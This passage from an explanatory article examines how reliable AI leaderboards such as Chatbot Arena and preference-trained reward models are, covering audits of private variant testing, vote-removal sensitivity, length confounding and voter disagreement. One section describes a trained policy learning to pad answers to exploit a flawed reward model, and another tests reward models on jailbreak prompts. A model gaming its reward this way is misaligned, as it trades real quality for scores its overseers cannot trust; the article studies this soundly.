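LMSYS's margins of error are valid only if the chance of each pairing eventually settles down, as well as staying above a minimum. Each new model on a live leaderboard changes those chances again. The margins are therefore least trustworthy just after a release, when interest in the ranking is usually highest, and most trustworthy for models that have been in the pool for a while.

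## How large are the distortions on real leaderboards?

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an audit of 2 million Arena battles and 243 models, and concluded that Arena's policies favoured a few large companies. Arena replied publicly, point by point. Researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, led the audit. They began it after noticing that one of those models was getting unusually few battles.

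| Finding | Evidence | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, Reka's in 3.3% | Counts from 5,864 sampled battles | It shows the best models more often to improve the site for users |
| 205 models had almost stopped receiving battles, but Arena listed only 47 as retired | Battle counts from March and April 2025 | It will mark retired models clearly |
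| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Estimate from battle counts | Open models received 40.9%, counting those with open weights |
| Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 | Models' answers when asked who trained them | Any developer can test as many variants as Arena has capacity for |
| Private testing can add 50 or 100 points to a published score | Simulation | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes |
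| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,069 and 1,052 | Real votes | The confidence intervals overlap |
| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related benchmark | Experiment with an AI judge | The benchmark is not Arena and has no human votes |

Singh and colleagues observed Arena's practices on the real site, but they mostly simulated how those practices affect the ranking. Their simulations produced the reorderings from retired models and sparse comparison graphs described earlier.

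### Who gets the battles?

Singh and colleagues estimated how often each model appeared by having a program start about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025. The two rates of 34% each come from a single day. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles on 28 February, and an unreleased Google model called "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152 on 31 January. Reka's rate of 3.3% comes from 5 of 151 battles.

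Chance can't explain a gap this wide, even though the samples are small and the comparison favours companies with many models. The 95% interval runs from about 25% to 44% for GPT-4.5 and from about 1% to 8% for Reka. Each company's figure is the highest for any of its models on any day, and Google had 25 models in the sample while Reka had one.

Both models that reached 34% were new, and Arena gives new models extra battles. Company size doesn't fully explain the differences. A model from the small company NexusFlow reached 10%, while Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus never exceeded 2% on days with at least 100 sampled battles.

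A model that Arena puts in 34% of battles collects votes about ten times as fast as one it puts in 3.3%, so after the same number of days its margin of error is about a third as wide. If Arena's weighting of pairs works as intended, the extra votes don't raise the model's score.

Arena had retired about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones, meaning that they had almost stopped receiving battles. If it had retired open models at the same rate as proprietary ones, about ten more open models would have stayed active.

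Singh and colleagues describe all 205 inactive models as "silently" retired, but this seems to be a mistake. Their breakdown by model type implies that about 38 of the 205 were on Arena's official list, which leaves about 167 silent retirements. That is still more than three times the number Arena had announced. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena publicly lists every model it retires from battles.

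Unreleased models also take battles away from public ones. The same policy guarantees that at least one model in each battle is public, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models.

### Who gets the data?

Extra battles also bring developers more data. A company that runs its own model for Arena can keep every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

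Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source ones. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its licence may restrict its use.) The two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%, so the disagreement about open models is mostly about which models to call open.

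Neither figure accounts for the different number of models in each group. The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and about 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one.

Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training three versions of a small Cohere model, each with the same amount of training but a different share of examples from Arena battles. An AI judge compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

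| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 Elo points on that benchmark, but the model's general knowledge didn't improve. Singh and colleagues expect a similar benefit on Arena because ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across models of very different ability doesn't show that a change in training will change a model's score equally on both. Human voters might notice much less of a difference than the AI judge did.

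A developer with last month's prompts could plausibly gain some benefit on Arena itself, because users repeat some of them the next month. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Nobody in this dispute measured how many points that benefit is worth with human voters.

### How does private testing raise a score?

Singh and colleagues identified private models by asking each one who had trained it. Besides Meta's 27, they found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic labs.

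The method isn't fully reliable. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT. Another 14 private models didn't reveal who made them. The sample also covers only the months before Llama 4 came out, when Meta had an unusual amount to test.

Arena denied giving large companies special treatment and pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, and its current policy does so. The promise suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

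Testing many variants can raise a published score even if all the variants are identical. Each variant's measured score is its true score plus a random error, and the highest measured score usually includes a positive error. If a developer publishes only that score, it will be too high on average.

For N identical variants, the average excess is

m_N × σ_noise

where σ_noise is the standard error of one score and m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, σ_noise is 6.3 Elo points. For 50 variants, m_N is 2.25, so the best score is about 14 points too high.

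Singh and colleagues use the approximation σ_noise × √(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points but is somewhat too high when N is this small. Arena's simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave about 11 points. Ties could explain most of the remaining difference. If a third of votes are ties, σ_noise falls to about 5.2 points and the excess to about 12.

The two sides therefore nearly agree about the size of luck's effect. Arena calls the effect minimal, but 11 points is more than the 7-point gap between its top two models.

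### Luck or a better model?

The larger gains in the audit appear only when the variants really differ. Write σ_true for the standard deviation of their true scores. The measured score of the chosen variant then exceeds the variants' average by m_N × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²), and this splits into two parts:

real gain = m_N × σ_true² / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

luck = m_N × σ_noise² / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

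Singh and colleagues use a σ_true of 20 points in one example. With 3,000 votes per variant, the gains in Elo points are:

| Variants tested | Luck, if identical | Luck, if different | Real gain, if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 4 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 4 | 43 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ in quality, because the winner is then usually a better model. More votes shrink the gain from luck towards zero but don't remove the gain from choosing a better variant.

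The latest version of the audit reports two different gains from its simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix. Under the formula above, measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticizes the original simulation for the same reason, since its result depended entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen.

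The note also argues that the real gain is not a problem, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is right for the published model. If voters truly prefer it by 43 points, its score should reflect that.

But a developer that submits only one model can't use test results to choose which model to publish. Singh and colleagues simulated two companies and found that the one with weaker models on average could rank higher by testing several and publishing the best. The ranking of the published models would be correct, but readers would be wrong to conclude that the winner generally built better models.

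The real gain can also come from qualities that matter only to Arena's voters. Suppose half the variance in the variants' true scores comes from usefulness and half from a chatty style that voters like but other users don't. On average, about half of the 43 points would then come from style.

Meta's Llama 4 is a real example of a model made for voters. Meta tested 27 private variants, and one then reached second place on the leaderboard, but it was not the version that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Its policy now requires developers seeking an early ranking to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

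Arena first responded to the audit by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this doesn't address cherry-picking, because the company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. He wanted each top model to be listed with the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

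New votes remove the luck only gradually if the old votes still count. In its reply, Arena proposed that when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the model's score would be called "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Suppose a model keeps 3,000 votes from private testing and adds 2,000 new ones. The old votes would make up 60% of the total, so an excess of 11 points would fall only to about 7. Using only the new votes would remove the excess at once but widen the margin of error. Arena's 2026 policy doesn't specify how many new votes a score needs to lose its "preliminary" label.

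### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested how luck affects scores based on real votes by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

Both scores had 95% margins of error of roughly 21 points, so the gap between them had a standard error of about 15. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so Arena was right that the result is within ordinary noise.

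The test shows that noise alone can move a model several places. If a developer always published the better of two such scores, it would gain about 6 points on average. But one pair of scores isn't enough to tell how large the average gain is in practice, or whether Arena's scores vary more than its margins of error imply.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the versions may really have differed. But Singh and colleagues call these figures "the extreme ends of the scores", so the usual gap may have been smaller. One such pair is not enough to estimate how much 27 variants of a leading model would typically differ.

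### Can two votes change the winner?

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* used real Arena votes to test a different weakness, sensitivity to the removal of a few votes. Removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) replaced GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation to find the most influential ones. Suppose a vote compares models a and b, and the gap of interest is between i and j. In the notation used earlier for margins of error, removing the vote changes the gap by about

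−(result − predicted result) × (L⁺_ia − L⁺_ib − L⁺_ja + L⁺_jb)

The result is 1 if a won and 0 if b won. The first bracket measures how surprising the vote was, and the second measures how strongly a battle between a and b affects the gap between i and j.

The method then works in four steps:

1. Choose a model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the closest pair.
2. Calculate every vote's influence on the gap between them.
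3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Refit all the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed.

The last step means every reported reversal is real. But the approximation adds up the votes' separate effects, so it can miss a smaller set of votes that would also produce a reversal. Failing to find a reversal doesn't prove the ranking is stable.

The two votes in this case were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are surprising, so removing one has a large effect for a single vote.

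Removing even a very unlikely loss barely changes a model's score. Suppose a model has 5,000 battles that each carry an average of 0.2 units of information, close to the maximum of 0.25. Removing a loss that had only a 5% chance of happening raises its score by 0.95/1,000 log-odds, or about 0.17 Elo points. Removing two such losses raises it by about a third of a point, while the standard error of the score is about 5.5 points, so two models were practically tied if two votes can reverse their order.

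### Why fragile doesn't mean biased

Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If one model beats another by 5,100 votes to 4,900, its lead is two standard errors, and removing 200 of its wins (2% of the votes) produces a tie. For a lead of two standard errors, this share shrinks as the number of votes grows. With a million votes, such a lead is 501,000 to 499,000, and removing 2,000 of the leader's wins (0.2% of the votes) produces a tie.

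A badly biased lead can be much harder to overturn. In the earlier example of silent visitors, A wins 60% of the votes only because its supporters vote more often. To produce a tie, we would have to remove a third of A's wins, or 20% of all votes. A test that removes votes would therefore make this false lead look far more secure than an unbiased near-tie.

Comparisons with other datasets also suggest that close scores matter more than anything peculiar to Arena:

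| Data | Votes or games | Number removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The researchers suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may help, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, which makes near-ties less likely, and has far fewer votes, so each vote is a larger share of the total.

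Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) applied a similar method to the same Arena dataset in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Two removals were enough in the other study, so the exact number depends on details of the fit or the search.

Their other results are more reassuring. They repeated the test, this time requiring the lower model to overtake the higher one by enough that the models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets, although some rankings still failed within the limit of 5% of votes. Even 30 random changes barely affected the overall order.

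Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that removing an influential model could reorder many of the others. But their experiment deleted the model's past battles, which Arena keeps when it retires a model, so retirement should usually cause a smaller change at first.

### Do preference rankings track accuracy?

The evidence so far concerns what can go wrong near the top of a ranking. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested whether pairwise comparisons get the broad order right. It ranked models by accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers, then compared that with a Bradley–Terry ranking based on an AI judge's preferences. The judge saw two models' answers to each question but not the answer key.

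| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 6% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 9% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 20% |

The first four rankings had rank correlations above 0.9 with accuracy. The correlation was weaker on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but comparing answers still worked much better than asking the same judge whether each answer was correct. Judging answers individually put 38% of pairs in the wrong order.

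The rankings still matched well on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard when Remeli and Hardt collected only 20% to 30% of the possible comparisons. They chose those comparisons at random, so their results support the view that random gaps do little harm. They did not test the uneven matchmaking, changing prompts or private selection found on Arena.

Correcting for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family made little difference to the rankings. In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, but the model that was more accurate overall still tended to win. One reason the judge preferred an answer in these cases was repetition after the final answer. Some of the agreement between the rankings and accuracy may therefore come from patterns that accurate models happen to share, and a developer could train a less accurate model to copy them.

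Remeli and Hardt also kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, although relaxing their selection rules had a limited effect. Their findings are good evidence that preference comparisons can separate strong models from weak ones on questions with a correct answer. They are much weaker evidence about the order of two models 7 Elo points apart, or about human votes on requests with no correct answer, such as writing a retirement speech.

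## How do the same flaws enter reward models?

A leaderboard like Arena's spreads millions of votes over a few hundred models. A reward model has to score individual answers, and most of these are compared only once because developers typically generate two answers to a prompt, ask someone which is better and move on. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that N answers then have only N/2 comparisons between them. By the earlier rule for random pairs, connecting 20,000 answers would take about ten opponents per answer on average, but here each answer has one.

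The comparison graph for 20,000 such answers consists of 10,000 separate pairs. In each pair, one answer won the only comparison, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would give neither answer a finite score.

A reward model avoids this because a neural network calculates the score from the text of the prompt and the answer. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y⁺ for the answer a voter preferred and y⁻ for the other one. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimise

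sum over comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

This is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

This formula depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change the sum, so each prompt's zero level is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If a poem scores 7 and a bug fix scores 3, the votes are no evidence that the poem is better. This doesn't matter when a developer chooses among answers to one prompt, but it does if the developer keeps every answer that scores above 5 or compares the average scores of models that answered different prompts.

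Sun and colleagues suggest asking people to compare answers to different prompts, which would connect the prompts. Their main argument is that people make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and answers to different prompts differ more on average. In one of their examples, people label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average answer quality varied as much between prompts as answer quality varies within a prompt, people would label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. But this assumes that people can compare a poem with a bug fix as easily as two poems, which seems doubtful.

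### How do shared features replace missing comparisons?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a simple reward model that gives each answer a list of known features, φ, and scores it with a weighted sum, θ·φ. A comparison provides information about the weights θ only through the difference between the two answers' features. The matrix

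Σ = average over comparisons of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ

records how much the compared answers differed in each direction. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, B limits the size of the weights, and λ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. C is a constant, and γ shrinks as the possible range of rewards widens.

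The right-hand side shrinks with more comparisons and a smaller λ. The left-hand side multiplies the error by Σ, so the error must be small in any direction where the compared answers often differed. If they never differed in some direction, Σ is zero there and the error can stay large however many votes people cast.

If each answer has its own feature, Σ is the graph Laplacian from before, with each link weighted by its share of the comparisons. The comparisons then cover every direction exactly when the comparison graph is connected. If answers share features, two answers can be ranked against each other even when no chain of comparisons connects them, but only if the features describe everything that matters to voters.

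### When length and accuracy always go together

Suppose a reward model scores answers as

a × (number of correct points) + b × (length in hundreds of words)

In each of 1,000 pairs, one answer makes one more correct point than the other and is also 100 words longer. People prefer the longer answer 73% of the time, so a + b = 1. The votes provide no other information about a and b.

| a | b | Predicted win rate in the pairs | Score for 4 correct points in 200 words | Score for 1 correct point in 1,000 words |
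|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 10 |

All three versions fit the votes equally well, but they disagree about which of the two answers on the right is better.

The software still has to pick one version. If both weights start at zero, every vote changes them by the same amount, so both end at 0.5. Length then gets half the credit, even though no vote shows that it matters. If the developer had measured length in single words, length would get nearly all the credit, because it would differ by 100 in each pair instead of by 1.

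A few pairs that break the pattern make the estimate of b more precise than many more pairs that follow it would. Suppose length has no effect, and the more accurate answer is 100 words shorter in 10 of the 1,000 pairs. The 95% interval for b then runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. With 100 such pairs, it narrows to about −0.23 to 0.23.

Real reward models are more flexible because they learn their own features. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network's predictions approach the true win probabilities as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the network's inputs. But their bound averages the error over pairs like those in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new kinds of answers.

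A reward model can also lack the features it needs. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference, even when voters have compared every pair. For example, suppose the reward depends only on length and the three answers have 100, 110 and 500 words. Everyone prefers the 100-word answer to the 110-word one, and 80% of voters prefer the 500-word answer to both. The fitted reward increases with length, so it scores the 110-word answer above the 100-word one. Adding features would solve this case, but Halpern and colleagues report that richer reward models can fail in the same way.

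### Why does training make the errors worse?

Developers use the reward model to train a language model, called the policy, to write high-scoring answers. If a and b are both 0.5, adding 100 words of padding raises an answer's score by 0.5 without adding a correct point, so the policy will tend to learn to pad its answers. The votes contain no data to correct this because nobody has compared padded answers with concise ones.

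Even random errors cause problems, because choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that scored too high by luck, just as publishing the best of many private variants does. Errors are largest where comparisons are few or missing. An answer that has been in only one comparison can get a very high score by winning it through luck. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with only four possible answers in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 units of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are.

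Their remedy is to lower each answer's score by an amount proportional to

√((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

where v is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The penalty is large for answers that differ from the reference in ways people have rarely compared. In the four-answer problem, this makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

For a large neural network, this penalty is hard to calculate. Developers more often penalise the policy for moving away from the language model it started as. The best policy under that penalty is

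new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the example, the padded answer scores 2.5 points more than the accurate one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of writing the padded answer instead of the accurate one by 12. With β = 4, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow an error, but it also limits real improvements.

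Testing a reward model on more pairs from its original dataset would miss this problem. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a more demanding test, which evaluates each reward model on the kind of answers that training with it produces. The researchers had nine reward models choose among an average of 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices. They then put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes.

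### What if voters disagree for unrecorded reasons?

The examples so far assume that voters share the same tastes apart from random noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied votes that depend on something the reward model isn't given, such as who is voting. They proved that if developers choose pairs uniformly at random and the reward model can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda scores, just as a balanced leaderboard ranks models.

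Halpern and colleagues give a more general version, in which each opposing answer counts in proportion to how often it appears in the comparisons. Changing which answers people compare can therefore change their ranking, even if the voters and their preferences stay the same.

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of answer to a question about vaccines: a plain explanation, a technical explanation and a list of journal articles. Beginners make up 60% of voters and prefer the plain explanation, then the technical one, then the list. The other 40% are specialists, who prefer the technical explanation, then the list, then the plain explanation. Voters compare pairs of independently drawn answers, and two answers of the same kind count as a tie.

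| Mix of answers (plain, technical, list) | Average win rate, plain | Average win rate, technical | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | Plain ahead by 36 Elo points |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 57% | 67% | Technical ahead by 82 Elo points |

Everyone prefers the technical explanation to the list, while the plain explanation beats the list only 60% of the time. Adding lists therefore helps the technical explanation more, and it ranks above the plain one when lists make up more than 20% of the answers. In both rows, however, 60% of voters prefer the plain explanation to the technical one.

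A much smaller change can also reverse a ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of voter and three answers. Raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, because those two are almost tied in direct comparisons (49.8% to 50.2%). The example uses direct preference optimization (DPO), so training the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem.

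Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four responses as competing answers and estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each one. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight among the responses changed which one came first. The effect can therefore occur with real preferences, but choosing a survey response about oneself is quite different from judging an AI model's answer.

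The choice of pairs can also favour some answers, for example if short answers are mostly compared with other short ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared the average satisfaction that standard training achieves with the best achievable average. They proved that if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the worst-case ratio of the best average to the achieved one has no upper limit. This result is weak evidence about typical losses, but it means that no general guarantee is possible without some control over how developers choose the pairs.

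Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical example in a public dataset from Anthropic. People chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model give a harmful answer.

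| Training votes | Jailbreaks on which the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at predicting helpfulness votes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which was wide when the two instructions conflicted. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. If a developer has recorded which instruction each voter received, it would be simpler to train a separate reward model for each instruction.

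More votes of the same kind can't always resolve such disagreements. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per voter can be enough to distinguish these cases. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long people take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

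### Which pairs should people compare?

Developers can collect pairs once from a fixed language model, or generate new ones from the policy as it changes. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) calls these offline and online learning. Pairs from the current policy, known as on-policy pairs, let people see and vote against new flaws, such as padded answers, as the policy develops them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which repeated training on new pairs gave better results than training on a fixed set.

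Their own analysis shows that on-policy pairs can also make a policy too uniform. They studied a training method called Identity Preference Optimization, for which the best policy is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × average win rate against the sampled answers)

Suppose only two answers, A and B, are in use, and 60% of people prefer A. A's average win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's, whatever the mix of the two. With β = 10, one round of training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 2.7. If developers start each round from the latest policy, five rounds multiply the odds by 148, and the policy almost never writes B, even though 40% of people prefer it.

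If preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep switching between answers. When it mostly writes answer A, training makes whatever beats A more likely, then whatever beats that answer, and so on. Chen and colleagues identify conditions under which training stabilizes, including smaller updates and less reliance on on-policy pairs. They report that experiments on real preference data agree with their analysis.

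Even when preferences contain no cycle, the choice of pairs can affect the order. Chen and colleagues proved that for some sets of preferences, the answer that beats every other can end up in any position except last, depending on which pairs are sampled. This can't happen if preferences get stronger as answers get further apart in the ranking, as they do under Bradley–Terry.

Active selection chooses pairs for the information they would add. Zhu and colleagues suggest picking the pair whose difference in features is least covered by earlier comparisons. In the example with length and accuracy, that means comparing a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one. Even if the policy rarely produces such pairs, they are useful because they show whether length or accuracy explains the earlier votes.

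Some developers instead keep only pairs with a clear winner, which removes noisy votes but can remove whole comparisons. In the vaccine example, keeping only pairs on which at least 80% of voters agree would leave just the comparison between the technical explanation and the list. No votes would remain on the plain explanation, although most people like it best.

Another option is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers do this, and that it ranks answers by how many others they beat. The plain explanation would come first under any mix of answers, since it beats both others 60–40. But a narrow majority would count as much as a unanimous one.

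Near-duplicates are a common source of uneven sampling, because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. For *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of voter, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two sets of comparisons, one of which included extra near-duplicate descriptions. Adding the near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art.

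Procaccia and colleagues then gave each description a weight based on how much of the space of possible answers was closer to it than to any other description. Near-duplicates split the space around them, so each gets less weight. With these weights, the duplicates barely changed the average rewards. The experiment used one prompt and simulated voters, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice. The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity between answers.

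### Attractive faces and stressed raters

Better coverage can't remove a bias in voters' own preferences. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated every image, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened whether the instructions asked about image quality or aesthetic preference, though the effect was larger for aesthetic preference.

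The researchers used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors. One used each set's less attractive real photograph and the other used its more attractive AI-generated image. The AI images finished about 124 Elo points ahead. When the researchers instead used the more attractive real photograph and the less attractive AI image, the real photographs led by about 12 points, but the average difference in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points on a 100-point scale instead of 34.

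The 124-point lead is probably much larger than any effect on a real leaderboard, because the researchers deliberately chose images that differed in attractiveness. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so liking an image may have raised its rating. The study provides better evidence that the bias exists than of how many points it adds to an image generator's score.

The bias also appeared in reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes, such as hair colour and face shape, to produce 16,000 images. In four of the five preference-trained reward models they tested, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score. The exception was ImageReward, whose training data came from people asked to judge how well images matched the prompt, their fidelity and their harmlessness. This is consistent with instructions affecting the bias, although the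 reward models also differ in other ways. Training image generators on such rewards made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes overrode prompts that asked for an unattractive face.

The conditions in which people vote might cause a similar shared bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful or distressing work could change which answers paid raters prefer. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) The effects of mood mostly cancel out if raters' moods vary independently around a stable average, but not if many raters work under the same strain.

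For example, suppose raters usually split evenly between a reassuring answer and a blunt one, but 60% prefer the reassuring answer after reviewing disturbing material. If 40% of the votes come from raters who have just reviewed such material, the reassuring answer wins 54% of the votes overall, which is a lead of about 28 Elo points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with five testable predictions but have no data yet, so the effect is still hypothetical. Public datasets rarely record raters' workload or what they saw earlier. A company could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning some raters to review disturbing material before they compare ordinary answers, although it would have to consider the harm to those raters.

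### Arena's AutoEvals

On 30 July 2026, Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank models on text, vision, image generation and code using reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. Arena (2026) presents the scores as immediate ratings for new models while human votes accumulate. Arena trained the image-generation reward model on more than 3 million preference pairs. On MMRB2, a benchmark from Meta, that model scored more than 9 points above the next-best reward model that scores images one at a time.

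This approach can avoid several problems with live battles. If every model answers the same prompts, no model gets weaker opponents or easier questions, and the arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels out. A new model also doesn't need thousands of visitors before it gets a score.

But the reward model learns from the same votes as the leaderboard, so it can inherit the preferences of Arena's visitors and the bias from those who leave without voting. It also scores new models based on votes about older ones. Suppose longer answers from older models were usually more accurate, and the reward model gives equal credit to accuracy and length, as in the earlier example. An older model that makes 3 correct points in 500 words scores 4. A new model that makes 4 correct points in 200 words scores only 3, although voters who care only about accuracy would prefer the new model 73% of the time.

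A high score on a benchmark like MMRB2 doesn't rule this mistake out unless the benchmark includes answers like the new model's. Arena can check for it by comparing each model's AutoEval score with its score from later human votes. This comparison will be most informative for models whose answers differ most from those in the training data. A good average match across all models could hide large errors on those few.

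## Which designs give a ranking that can be trusted?

A platform can avoid most of the bias from uneven matchmaking by planning its comparisons before anyone votes. The classical plan is a balanced incomplete block design, in which every item appears equally often and every pair of items appears together equally often. Suppose a platform wants to compare seven AI models, A to G, and asks each voter to rank three answers to one prompt. Seven voters can cover every pair:

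ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB, GAC

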